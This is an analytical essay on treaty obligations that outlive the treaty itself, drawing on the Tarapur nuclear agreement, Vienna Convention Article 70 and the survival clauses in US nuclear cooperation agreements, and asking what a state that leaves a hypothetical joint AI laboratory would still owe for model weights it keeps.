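# Obligations that survive the end of treaties and nuclear cooperation agreements, and what should outlive a joint AI laboratory

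## How treaties end and what can outlast them

A surviving obligation is a duty that a state must still perform after the treaty that created the duty has ended or the state has left the treaty. Most treaty duties do not survive. Those that do often concern something that one side handed over and the other side kept. Nuclear trade has produced many such duties, because reactor fuel lasts far longer than the agreements under which governments sell it.

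For example, in August 1963 the United States and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, a treaty under which one state supplies another with nuclear material, equipment or technology for peaceful use. The United States would sell India enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at the Tarapur power station, on India's west coast, and India guaranteed that nothing it received would be used for atomic weapons or any other military purpose. The treaty came into force on 25 October 1963 and had a term of thirty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, printed the treaty in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) with a list of the first deliveries, which included 598 fuel elements holding about 83 tonnes of uranium.

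A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, estimated that Tarapur would have produced about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium by 1993, enough for 225 bombs. Some of it would come from French fuel, because France took over deliveries in 1982, on the terms of the 1963 treaty, after a change in US law had stopped American exports. When the treaty's thirty-year term ended in October 1993, India still had the spent fuel and the plutonium in it.

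For years, India had maintained that every duty ended with the treaty, while the US State Department held that inspection and the promise of peaceful use would last as long as India had the material. The 1987 article takes the American side, and its best argument is about timing. Uranium shipped in 1987 would enter the reactors by 1989, come out by 1992 and cool in a pond until about 1993, so its plutonium would be ready for extraction just as the restrictions lapsed under India's reading. The article argues that no supplier would have meant to sell on those terms, so the thirty-year limit must apply only to the promise to buy and sell fuel.

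That is a decent argument, but the treaty's wording gives some support to both sides. India's guarantee against military use has no end date of its own, which helps the American reading. The Indian reading is helped by the rule on returning the material. India had to send it back on request if either side terminated the treaty because talks on international inspection had failed, but the drafters wrote no such rule for ordinary expiry. Business India (1993), an Indian magazine, wrote as the treaty ran out that India had a strong legal case for extracting the plutonium.

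International inspections were due to stop at the same time, because the 1971 agreement that brought the IAEA to Tarapur lasted only as long as the 1963 treaty. India and the agency exchanged letters in October and December 1993 to cover the gap, and a new agreement, the *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), came into force on 1 March 1994. In it India promised to keep the same material out of nuclear weapons, nuclear explosives and any other military use. Inspections continue until the agency has released every item, or until both sides agree to stop. The IAEA still lists this agreement among those with India and gives no end date.

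A duty therefore outlived the treaty, but it was narrower. The 1963 treaty gave the United States a say over where India could extract the plutonium and whether India could send material abroad. The 1994 agreement has no equivalent. The United States is not a party to it, and India now owes its promise to the IAEA. The reactors have also outlasted the thirty-year life predicted in the 1987 article. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that India restarted one in December 2025 and has since reconnected the other, after a refurbishment meant to give ten more years of operation.

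### The nuclear vocabulary

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enriched uranium contains a higher share. Tarapur's first fuel was enriched to between about 1.4 and 2.5 per cent, and the treaty capped enrichment at 20 per cent. Weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent.

Plutonium forms in the fuel of any uranium reactor. Before anyone can use it, a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The main isotope, plutonium-239, has a half-life of roughly 24,000 years, so about 99.9 per cent of it remains after a thirty-year treaty expires.

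Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material stays in permitted use. Operators keep records of what comes in, what goes out and what they lose, and inspectors compare these records with what they find. The IAEA applies safeguards in most of the world. A state accepts its inspections by signing a safeguards agreement, not merely by joining the agency (IAEA, 2021).

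Most states sign a safeguards agreement because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they choose the facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect. India never joined the NPT. It has item-specific safeguards agreements, such as the 1994 Tarapur agreement, which cover only the material, equipment or facilities on an agreed list. Only three states still had item-specific agreements in 2021. In 2024, 190 states were under safeguards of some type, according to Nuclear Engineering International's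 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The difference between the two main types of inspection agreement matters once a supply treaty ends. A state with a comprehensive agreement remains under inspection whatever happens to its contracts with a supplier. India's 1971 inspection agreement was tied to the term of its supply treaty, so inspections at Tarapur continued after October 1993 only because India agreed to new arrangements with the agency.

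Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a separate organisation from the European Union but has the same member states. It runs its own inspections alongside those of the IAEA and makes nuclear cooperation agreements on behalf of its members.

US law uses the term "special nuclear material", the IAEA uses "special fissionable material", and the Euratom treaty uses "special fissile materials". All three terms cover plutonium and enriched uranium, and for most purposes they are interchangeable. Their exact scope can differ, however. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, may add substances to the American category by its own decision, so duties based on different definitions may not cover the same materials.

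### How a treaty stops binding

The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Termination ends a treaty for all its parties, while withdrawal is one party's exit from a treaty that stays in force among the others.

A treaty ends most simply when its agreed term runs out, and this is routine in nuclear trade. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2024), a primer for the US Congress, lists the dates for all the current American agreements, known as 123 agreements after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Most have a thirty-year term. Some then renew automatically every five years, while others have no renewal terms, such as those with Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which expire in 2029. South Africa's agreement expired in December 2022 and was then extended to 4 December 2026.

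The parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all consent. They may do this indirectly by concluding a later treaty on the same subject, if they intend it to replace the first or if the two are too incompatible to apply at the same time.

Withdrawal depends mostly on what the treaty allows. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default is that no party may leave unless the parties intended to permit exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the party leaving must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty normally stays in force after parties leave, even if fewer remain than it needed to enter into force. A body with ten founding members could shrink to three and still bind all three, unless its founders had provided otherwise.

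A treaty can also end because of a breach, but only a material one, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may then terminate or suspend it. If there are more parties, the others must agree unanimously to terminate the treaty or expel the offender, although a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Termination is not automatic, and a state that wants it must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. A state cannot escape a treaty simply by violating it, because its own breach gives it no right to terminate.

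While a treaty is suspended, the parties covered by the suspension need not perform it, but the treaty continues to exist, and they must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption.

A supplier has to be careful when suspending a treaty, because a full suspension excuses both sides from their obligations. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on India's promise of peaceful use, and Canada ended its nuclear cooperation. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* treats this as a suspension of Canada's performance alone, with India's promise still in force. That reading works only if the suspension was partial. The Vienna Convention allows an injured party to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part", so a supplier in Canada's position should make clear that it is halting only its own deliveries. Negotiators can also write a narrow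 power of suspension into the agreement. Under a 2010 arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing, the United States may decide on its own to suspend its consent to reprocessing, according to the commentary in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010).

### Four routes to survival

Once a treaty has ended, or a party has left, a duty can still bind in one of four ways.

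1. The default law of treaties: under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention the parties no longer have to perform the treaty, but they keep the rights, obligations and legal situations that its performance had already created.
2. A survival clause: the treaty itself lists the duties that continue, and until when.
3. A separate instrument: the parties put the duty in another agreement with its own duration, which the end of the first does not touch.
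4. Responsibility for past breaches: a state that broke the treaty while it was in force still has to answer for the breach afterwards, under a separate body of law that the Vienna Convention leaves alone.

The Tarapur agreement had no survival clause, and the two governments were in effect arguing over how much it could preserve without one. The third route kept the material under inspection, but it needed India's signature in 1993 and 1994, when India believed it had no remaining obligations. A supplier that waits until expiry to ask for a new agreement is relying on goodwill or whatever leverage it has left. The 1987 article had warned of this problem. Each year of deliveries brought the reactors nearer the end of their expected lives, so India had less to lose by refusing.

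American law now pushes negotiators towards the second route. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a 123 agreement with a state that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state must normally guarantee that safeguards on the transferred material and equipment continue permanently. It must also give the United States the right to demand the items back (a "right of return") if the other state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

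The fourth route is less useful to a supplier worried about the future because it deals with wrongs that a state has already committed. If a state kept every promise until the treaty ended and then used the plutonium for military purposes, the supplier would first have to show, by one of the other three routes, that a promise still bound the state.

### The same question for an AI laboratory

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers a computer adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The weights are stored as files, so someone can take a copy out of the building and leave the original in place.

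A joint laboratory here means a body that several states set up to develop advanced AI together. Its members would share the costs, send researchers and receive some form of access to the results, which might include copies of the weights. Suppose that after some years one member withdraws, lawfully and with proper notice, and has the weights on its own machines. It may also have derived models, which its engineers made by training the laboratory's models further, merging them, or training new models on their outputs. Its researchers also go home knowing how the laboratory does its work.

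Nuclear suppliers have faced a version of the last problem, with little success. The United States trained more than a thousand Indian scientists, and *Stopping the Indian Bomb* observes that there was no way to make them forget what they had learned. Designs were just as hard to control. India built its reactors at Madras by copying a Canadian design it had received for another site. Its agreement with Canada did not forbid copying, so India could treat the new reactors as its own and their plutonium as not covered by any promise to Canada. A state that left a joint laboratory and trained a new model using the laboratory's methods could make the same argument if the founding treaty covered only the files.

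A member that withdraws still has copies of the weights and a trained staff, but the treaty that governed both no longer binds it. What does it still owe the remaining states, and for how long?

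## What Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves by default

If a treaty does not specify what a departing state still owes, Article 70 applies by default. It releases the parties "from any obligation further to perform the treaty", but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation "created through the execution of the treaty prior to its termination".

"Execution" here means carrying out the treaty. If a buyer received uranium in the treaty's last year and has not paid for it, the delivery created a debt, and that debt survives. A peaceful-use pledge, the buyer's promise to keep supplied items out of nuclear explosives or military use, is harder to classify. The pledge was in the treaty from signature, so keeping it looks like further performance, which the buyer no longer owes. But it applied to a particular batch of uranium only once that batch arrived, so it also looks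 like an obligation created by execution. The wording fits both readings, so lawyers go back to the drafting record.

### What the drafters meant to keep

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the text that became the Convention, and its British member Sir Humphrey Waldock prepared the drafts. Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, proposed that termination should not affect "the validity of any act performed or of any right acquired" under the treaty. He thought this largely self-evident. The proposal was meant to stop a state from arguing that the end of a treaty invalidated what the parties had done under it.

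His draft left out obligations, as did the version that the International Law Commission (1963) sent to governments, which protected past acts and the situations resulting from them. The British government asked about obligations that a state had already incurred when it denounced a treaty. Waldock (1966), in *Sixth Report on the Law of Treaties*, answered that the Commission had always assumed they would survive. He now thought it safer to say so in the text, since readers might infer from a clause protecting only lawful acts that obligations lapsed. His new clause preserved rights accrued and obligations incurred before termination, including any that arose from a breach.

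The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 847th meeting* (1966) covers the members' discussion of the clause on 9 May 1966. Manfred Lachs of Poland pointed out that "obligations incurred" could mean either those that states take on when they conclude a treaty or those that arise later, while the treaty operates. He thought that only the later kind should survive. Grigory Tunkin of the Soviet Union agreed, reasoning that duties laid down in the treaty itself would have lapsed with it. Roberto Ago of Italy said much the same, and no member at that meeting argued that duties laid down in the treaty itself should survive.

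A buyer who wants to be free of a peaceful-use pledge could quote all three men, but they were classifying obligations in general, and none of them discussed a promise attached to goods that the buyer would keep for decades. Their examples were simpler. Angel Paredes of Ecuador imagined a new ban on spreading nuclear weapons that interrupted an existing sale of them. The seller could no longer deliver the weapons but would have to refund any money already received. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay imagined a treaty under which one state built a factory to supply another with synthetic drugs, until a new legal rule banned the trade. Past deliveries and payments would stay lawful, neither side would owe any more of them, and the state that built the factory could not claim its cost.

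A drafting committee then merged Waldock's clauses into nearly the present text. Waldock told members that the formula protected the parties' legitimate interests while leaving aside the doctrine of "vested rights", which Tunkin had called a source of abuse. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 865th meeting* (1966) gives the vote as 13 to none, with one abstention. Ago secured a last change in July. He wanted "of the parties" placed so that it also governed "legal situation", because the article was meant to protect states and not private persons (International Law Commission, 1966). A company that invested in reliance on a treaty therefore has to find protection outside the article.

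The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* records that members knew lawyers disagreed about why the results of a completed transaction outlast the treaty behind it, and decided they did not need to settle the point. They were right about debts and transfers of ownership, but the point is central to continuing promises, because the reason a delivery remains effective might also determine whether the conditions attached to it do.

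### Leaving while the others stay

The second paragraph of Article 70 applies the rule between the departing state and each remaining party from the date the withdrawal takes effect. An earlier draft referred to the denunciation or withdrawal itself, and the Netherlands objected that many treaties stay in force for some time after a party gives notice. Waldock accepted the objection and applied it to the whole paragraph. A state that gives twelve months' notice must therefore perform the treaty in full for those twelve months, and anything that falls due in that time remains due afterwards.

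The release also applies to both sides. If one of ten members left a joint AI laboratory, it would lose its claim to models the laboratory produced later, and the other nine would lose their claim to its future contributions. They could still collect any contribution that fell due before the exit date.

Article 70 covers treaties between states. Many nuclear agreements include an international organisation, such as the IAEA or Euratom, and a second Vienna Convention, concluded in 1986, deals with those. Its Article 70 extends the same rule to organisations. The 1986 Convention is not in force because fewer than the required thirty-five states have ratified it, and ratifications by organisations do not count towards the total. For now, its rules bind only to the extent that they match customary law, the unwritten law based on what states consistently do and accept as binding.

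The 1969 Convention does not apply to treaties that states concluded before it bound them, and neither the United States nor India is a party. In their dispute over Tarapur, either government could therefore cite Article 70 only as evidence of customary law. The 1969 Convention would apply to a laboratory's founding treaty among its member states, subject to the laboratory's own relevant rules. An agreement between the laboratory and its host country would come under the 1986 Convention.

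### Agreeing on something else

The defaults in Article 70 apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so the parties can choose to preserve more or less, either when they write the treaty or when they end it. The International Law Commission gave two examples of treaties that include such terms. Under a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, liability for a nuclear accident was to continue for a certain period after the convention ended, if the ship was licensed while the convention was in force. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that denounces the convention remains answerable for what it did while it was a party.

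The best-known modern example is the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy and allows investors to take governments to arbitration. A state can leave on a year's notice, but Article 47 continues the treaty's protection of existing investments for twenty years after the state leaves. Italy's exit took effect at the start of 2016. In 2017 the British oil company Rockhopper began a case against Italy over a refused offshore permit, and in 2022 it won about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the twenty-year clause.

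Article 47 reaches much further than Article 70. Under Article 70 alone, an investor's home state could still complain about something Italy did in 2014. Article 47 also obliges Italy to keep treating old investments as the treaty requires until 2036, so a measure adopted in 2030 could still breach the treaty. The European Union itself left on 28 June 2025, so its twenty years run to June 2045.

Most EU governments would like the twenty-year clause to stop applying among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover claims by an investor from one member state against another. In June 2024 the EU and every member state except Hungary signed a declaration that the twenty-year clause cannot support such claims either, and never could have. They also agreed on the text of a treaty to the same effect, which would need ratification.

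The words "never could have" matter because the governments are taking no rights away if the clause never covered these disputes. If it did cover them, the governments are changing the treaty among only some of its parties. The Vienna Convention permits this only within limits, and the Energy Charter Treaty has its own article protecting investors from later agreements that give them less. Most arbitral tribunals had already refused to accept that EU law deprived them of jurisdiction, and a declaration does not oblige them to change their minds. But courts inside the EU follow the Court of Justice and may refuse to enforce the tribunals' awards. Investors from outside the EU keep the clause's protection either way.

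Article 70 gives little help to either the member states or investors. It allows "the parties" to agree otherwise, but the 26 member states and the EU are only some of the parties. Investors cannot rely on the part that preserves existing rights, because Ago's amendment limited it to states.

### Duties with a second source

A treaty sometimes repeats a duty that a state would owe anyway. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, the state still owes that duty after the treaty ends or the state withdraws from it. Waldock included the rule in his 1963 draft out of caution. Some treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949 on the conduct of war, expressly provide that a state which denounces them keeps its duties under general international law, but most do not. He gave the example of the Genocide Convention, which allows denunciation and has no such provision, although no state could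 gain a right to commit genocide by leaving it.

The second source can also be another treaty, as Waldock's commentary makes clear, and in nuclear trade it usually is. If a supply agreement that bars a buyer from making explosives with the supplied uranium expires, a buyer that belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state still may not make explosives with that uranium or any other. (Whether a state that leaves the NPT keeps duties over material it obtained as a member is a separate dispute.) But many supply agreements forbid all military use, while the NPT forbids only nuclear weapons and other explosives, so once the supply agreement had expired, the buyer could lawfully use the uranium in a submarine reactor. India was outside the NPT, so its duties depended much more on the Tarapur treaty itself.

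Article 43 will be less useful for AI. No general treaty forbids a state from copying or retraining a model, so a state that leaves a laboratory would seldom owe the same duties under other international law.

### A broken duty that has since expired

Waldock's 1966 clause would have preserved rights arising from a breach. He did not want an injured state to lose its claim to reparation by terminating the treaty in response. Several members disliked the clause. Shabtai Rosenne of Israel wanted it moved to the article on breach, and Ago found it "rather startling" and did not want responsibility mentioned at that point.

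The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that dealing with the consequences of breach would have meant covering the whole law of reparation and the excuses a state may offer for not performing, both of which the Commission was going to study separately. It left them out for that reason, not because it thought breaches should go unpunished. It therefore added a general reservation, now in Article 73, under which the law of treaties does not prejudge any question of state responsibility.

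An arbitration between New Zealand and France shows how the two bodies of law apply together. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, killing a crew member. According to the summary of the France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior* (1990), two of the agents, Major Mafart and Captain Prieur, pleaded guilty to manslaughter and criminal damage and received ten-year sentences. France wanted them back, and after a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, the two governments agreed in July 1986 that the agents would spend three years at a French military base on the Pacific island of Hao and that neither would leave without both governments' consent.

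Mafart went back to France for medical treatment in December 1987, after about seventeen months on the island. Prieur followed in May 1988. France did not send either of them back. New Zealand went to arbitration and asked the tribunal to order France to return them to the island for the rest of their time.

The tribunal's chairman, Jiménez de Aréchaga, had taken part in the drafting debates of 1966. The tribunal accepted that Mafart's medical evacuation was justified, but held that France had broken the agreement by failing to return him after his treatment ended. France had also breached it by removing Prieur and failing to bring her back. But a majority refused to order either of them back to Hao, because the three-year duty had begun on 22 July 1986 and so had ended on 22 July 1989, whether or not France had complied with it. The New Zealand arbitrator, Sir Kenneth Keith, disagreed on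 this point.

France still had to answer for what it had done before that date. The tribunal relied on a remark by the International Court of Justice in the *Northern Cameroons* case of 1963 that the end of a trusteeship agreement would not end a claim for damage caused by breaching it. Waldock had cited the same case in arguing for his clause on accrued obligations. As a remedy, the tribunal publicly declared that France had breached its obligations, and recommended that France pay two million dollars into a fund for friendly relations between the two countries.

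In this case a duty expired, but the treaty that contained it did not end. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Exchanges of Letters* (1986), an entry in the government's treaty register, lists the agreement as still in force. The tribunal's distinction also applies when a treaty ends. An injured state can obtain a remedy for a breach after the duty has expired, but it cannot have the duty reinstated. That is little help to a state that mainly wanted the duty performed, and France in effect waited until its duty expired. Negotiators who fear the same outcome could provide that the duty's term stops running while a party is in breach.

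### One shipment of uranium, five questions

Suppose a supplier agrees to sell 100 tonnes of enriched uranium over twenty years. When the agreement expires, the supplier has delivered 80 tonnes, and the buyer has not paid for the last 10 tonnes delivered. The buyer took ownership of each load on delivery. It promised to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes and to keep the supplier's fuel design secret, and neither promise has an end date. In the fifteenth year, the buyer secretly moved some spent fuel to a weapons programme. The agreement has no survival clause, and the buyer has made no similar promise to anyone else.

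Title is the easiest question to settle. The buyer still owns the 80 tonnes after expiry because the transfer was already complete. Ago made the same point in 1966 about treaties that hand over territory: the clause has been fully carried out once the transfer takes place, so what later happens to the treaty does not affect the transfer. If the supplier had kept title and leased the fuel, its ownership would also survive expiry. Nobody seriously disputes either answer. The remaining 20 tonnes stay with the supplier, which no longer has to sell them.

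The debt for the last ten tonnes also survives, and is the kind of accrued obligation the British government had in mind. The outcome is less clear if the buyer had paid in advance for some of the 20 tonnes that never came. Several governments asked for a rule of fair adjustment where only one side had performed. The International Law Commission sympathised, but thought the cases would differ too much for a general rule and left the matter to good faith. The buyer should therefore get a refund, but the two sides could argue for a long time about deductions.

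The diversion in the fifteenth year breached the treaty while it was in force, and after *Rainbow Warrior* there is little doubt that the buyer remains liable for it. The remedy is contested. The supplier would presumably want the plutonium put back under peaceful use. If it demands that the buyer resume keeping its promise, the demand fails once the promise has expired, as New Zealand's did. The supplier has a better case if it demands restitution, meaning that the buyer must restore the position that existed before the wrong, because restitution repairs a past breach and does not require the old duty to still be in force. New Zealand had presented its request as restitution, but the tribunal in 1990 treated it as a demand that France resume keeping its promise.

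Whether the peaceful-use pledge survives for uranium the buyer did not divert is the most important question here, and it is contested. The supplier can argue that each delivery created a legal situation, uranium in the buyer's hands subject to a limit on its use, and that Article 70 preserves it. In the drafting debate, though, members wanted duties laid down in the treaty itself to lapse. By the supplier's reasoning, inspection rights, reporting duties and vetoes over reprocessing would also survive, because they too attach to delivered material. Expiry would then release the parties from little more than future sales. The American side in the Tarapur dispute was content with roughly that result, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule whose first effect is to release the parties.

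The supplier's better argument starts from the opening words of Article 70, because a treaty can "otherwise provide" without a clause headed "survival". In the 1966 debate, Rosenne suggested that the commentary should explain that an agreement on the effects of termination might be implied in the treaty. A court could well find that the parties meant a pledge to last if it limits what may be done with the uranium, has no end date and would be nearly pointless if it stopped while the material was still usable. The buyer would reply that the published commentary mentions only express provisions and conditions the parties agree on when the treaty ends, and that governments know how to write a survival clause when they want one. The result would depend on the treaty's wording, and no court ever decided the point for Tarapur.

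The secrecy promise is contested for similar reasons. Keeping quiet next year looks like further performance, but the supplier shared the design only because the buyer had promised secrecy, so it can again argue that the parties must have meant the promise to last. If that argument fails, the supplier has fewer other protections. The NPT might still forbid another buyer to turn the uranium into weapons, but it would not require that buyer to protect a fuel design. The supplier would also need a ruling before the buyer published the design, because afterwards an arbitrator could award compensation but could not restore its secrecy.

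## Survival clauses in nuclear cooperation agreements

A survival clause settles in advance whether promises about delivered material outlast the agreement that contained them, a question Article 70 leaves open. Article 20(2) of the nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Russia signed in May 2008 keeps six articles in effect after the agreement ends. The National Academies Press' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reprints the text.

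Those articles cover storage and transfers abroad, reprocessing and other changes to the material, the share of mixed plutonium that counts as supplied, physical protection, peaceful use, and safeguards. All of them concern things a government has already received. The articles on promoting trade, scientific research and protecting the environment are not on the list, so they end with the agreement.

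The surviving duties apply to nuclear material, equipment, components and moderators (substances such as heavy water that slow neutrons in a reactor), and to nuclear material made by using them. A delivered item comes under the agreement only if the recipient's authorities confirm to the supplier's authorities that the agreement will cover it. A supplier that ships without this confirmation may therefore have no surviving rights over the shipment. The current US agreement with India has the same rule.

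The Russian clause still applies after the agreement, or any cooperation under it, expires or is terminated or suspended. Including suspension avoids the difficulty Canada faced after India's 1974 test.

In the example of the 100 tonnes of uranium, this clause would have settled the most important question, because the buyer's peaceful-use pledge would still apply to all 80 tonnes delivered. The supplier would also keep a veto over reprocessing. The bill for the last ten tonnes and the promise to keep the fuel design secret would still depend on Article 70, because the clause does not cover payment and none of the six articles protects information.

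### The nine conditions in American law

Section 123(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements for an American nuclear cooperation agreement. Only one of them, the guarantee of safeguards, expressly mentions the end of the agreement.

| Paragraph | What the partner must accept | Words on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards on supplied items and on special nuclear material used in them or made with them | As long as the partner has jurisdiction or control, even if the agreement is "terminated or suspended for any reason" |
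| 2 | IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, if the partner is a non-nuclear-weapon state | A condition of "continued" US supply |
| 3 | No use for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose | None |
| 4 | A US right to demand items back after a nuclear explosion or the end of an IAEA safeguards agreement | None |
| 5 | No transfer abroad or to unauthorised persons without US consent | None |
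| 6 | Adequate physical security | None |
| 7 | No reprocessing, enrichment or similar change without US approval | None |
| 8 | Storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the US has approved | None |
| 9 | The same conditions for material and plants made with supplied sensitive technology | None of its own |

A partner that wanted to escape the peaceful-use pledge could argue that the pledge ends with the agreement, because Congress expressly required only safeguards to continue afterward. The United States would presumably answer, as it did over Tarapur, that the pledge lasts as long as the material does.

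Section 123(a), however, only sets out what American negotiators must obtain, while a foreign government is bound by the agreement it signed. If negotiators just copied out the nine conditions, inspectors could still be counting the plutonium after the agreement ended while the two governments argued over whether the promise not to make bombs from it still applied. Survival clauses settle the question by listing the other duties that continue alongside safeguards.

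The United States enforces the requirement for IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material differently, by stopping supply to a partner that does not meet it. This gives it no leverage over a partner that has finished buying, although a partner in the NPT would still have to accept the same inspections under that treaty.

The last condition deals with copying. It extends all the other conditions to any plant a partner builds using supplied "sensitive nuclear technology", and to the special nuclear material made there. In the current US–India agreement, the term covers unpublished information important to plants for enrichment, reprocessing or making plutonium fuel. It would cover a power reactor design only if both governments had agreed to treat the design as sensitive, so the condition would have been of limited help to Canada when India copied its reactor design at Madras.

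The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions after finding that requiring it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence. Congress must vote to approve an exempted agreement, whereas an ordinary one can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. India needed special treatment because it has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the Hyde Act of 2006 allowed the president to waive several requirements for an agreement with India.

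Most of these conditions came after the Tarapur treaty. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) compares them with the original 1954 list, which required little more than safeguards, a ban on military use and limits on passing material to others. That list included no right of return, no veto over reprocessing and no requirement that safeguards continue after termination. Negotiators drafted the 1963 Tarapur treaty under the 1954 law. Congress adopted the longer list in 1978, partly because of India's 1974 nuclear test.

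### How the new law stopped fuel for Tarapur

The 1978 law made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to any state that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. India refused to accept them, so fuel for Tarapur no longer qualified for an ordinary export licence. Kerr and Nikitin explain that if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that an export fails the legal tests, the president may authorise it anyway unless Congress objects. President Carter did so for Tarapur in 1980, and the Senate let the decision stand by two votes. American supply stopped soon afterwards, and France took over in 1982.

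*Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, by an Indian critic of American policy, describes the plant as "left high and dry". India could also argue that the cut-off was a material breach by the United States, and that a state that had stopped meeting its own treaty obligations was in a weak position to insist that India meet its obligations.

The treaty had no clause separating India's promises about delivered fuel from the American promise to deliver more, so the State Department had to infer that separation from the treaty's purpose. The French deliveries helped the department's case because they kept the reactors running on the treaty's terms and made it harder for India to claim that it had lost the benefit of the bargain.

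India's 1994 safeguards agreement with the IAEA made it unnecessary to decide who was right, but it left the United States with only a disputed claim to a say over whether the Tarapur fuel could be reprocessed or sent abroad. A clause like the one in the Russian agreement would have preserved its say over both.

### What India agreed to the second time

The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) contains the agreement that now governs nuclear trade between the two countries. The agreement took effect in December 2008 with a forty-year term, after which it renews every ten years unless one side gives notice. This time the negotiators included a survival clause, Article 16(3).

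| | US–India | US–Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Termination, expiry, withdrawal | Termination, expiry, suspension |
| Peaceful use | Survives (Art. 9) | Survives (Art. 12) |
| Safeguards | Survive (Arts. 5.6(c) and 10) | Survive (Art. 13) |
| Reprocessing and other changes | Survives (Art. 6) | Survives (Art. 9) |
| Storage and transfer abroad | Survives (Art. 7) | Survives (Art. 8) |
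| Physical protection | Survives (Art. 8) | Survives (Art. 11) |
| Talks on disputes | Survives (Art. 15) | Not listed (Art. 18) |
| Fuel-supply assurances | Not listed (Art. 5.6(a) and (b)) | None |
| Right of return | Not listed (Art. 14) | None |
| What finally ends the duties | The items leave the holder's territory, jurisdiction and control, or both governments agree that the material is no longer usable | The items leave, become unusable or practicably irrecoverable, or both governments agree otherwise |

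Using the fuel rarely ends the duties. Fission destroys some of the uranium-235, but the spent fuel still contains uranium, along with new plutonium. Under the Russian agreement, a duty ends for an item that has become "practicably irrecoverable", which might describe a little uranium scattered through a large volume of waste. Russia could decide for itself whether an item meets this factual test, although the United States could dispute the decision. Under the Indian agreement, material counts as unusable only when both governments agree that it is, so either can prolong the duties by withholding consent. The Indian test also applies only to nuclear material, so a supplied reactor vessel stays under the clause even as scrap, until it leaves India's control or the governments agree otherwise.

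Neither country can escape its obligations by shipping plutonium abroad, because the article on transfers also survives and an unapproved shipment would breach it. Material at an overseas site remains covered as long as the holder has jurisdiction or control over it.

The surviving provisions of the Russian and Indian agreements differ greatly on reprocessing. Russia needs American agreement to reprocess supplied fuel, and that requirement survives. India already has American consent in principle, provided that it uses a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards and follows agreed procedures, and this consent also survives. Article 14 of the Indian agreement, which lets either side suspend the procedures in exceptional circumstances, is not among the surviving articles. The procedures agreed in 2010 have their own suspension article, which covers national security and serious threats to the physical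 protection of the plant or the material. If those procedures ended with the main agreement, India could claim that it still had consent and that the United States could no longer suspend it. The United States would answer that the consent has no effect without procedures in force.

Article 7, which forbids either country to send supplied information abroad without the other's agreement, also survives. But the survival clause lasts only as long as supplied material, equipment or components remain, and information does not count. Once the last of the American items are gone from India, the clause no longer requires India to keep the supplied information at home, even if India still has it.

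Article 5.6(c) is the most awkward of the surviving provisions. After the Tarapur cut-off, India wanted protection against losing its fuel again. The United States promised to support a strategic reserve of fuel for the lifetime of India's reactors and, if supplies failed, to join India in convening friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. In return, India would place its civilian facilities under safeguards "in perpetuity". The subparagraph also provides for "corrective measures that India may take" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops.

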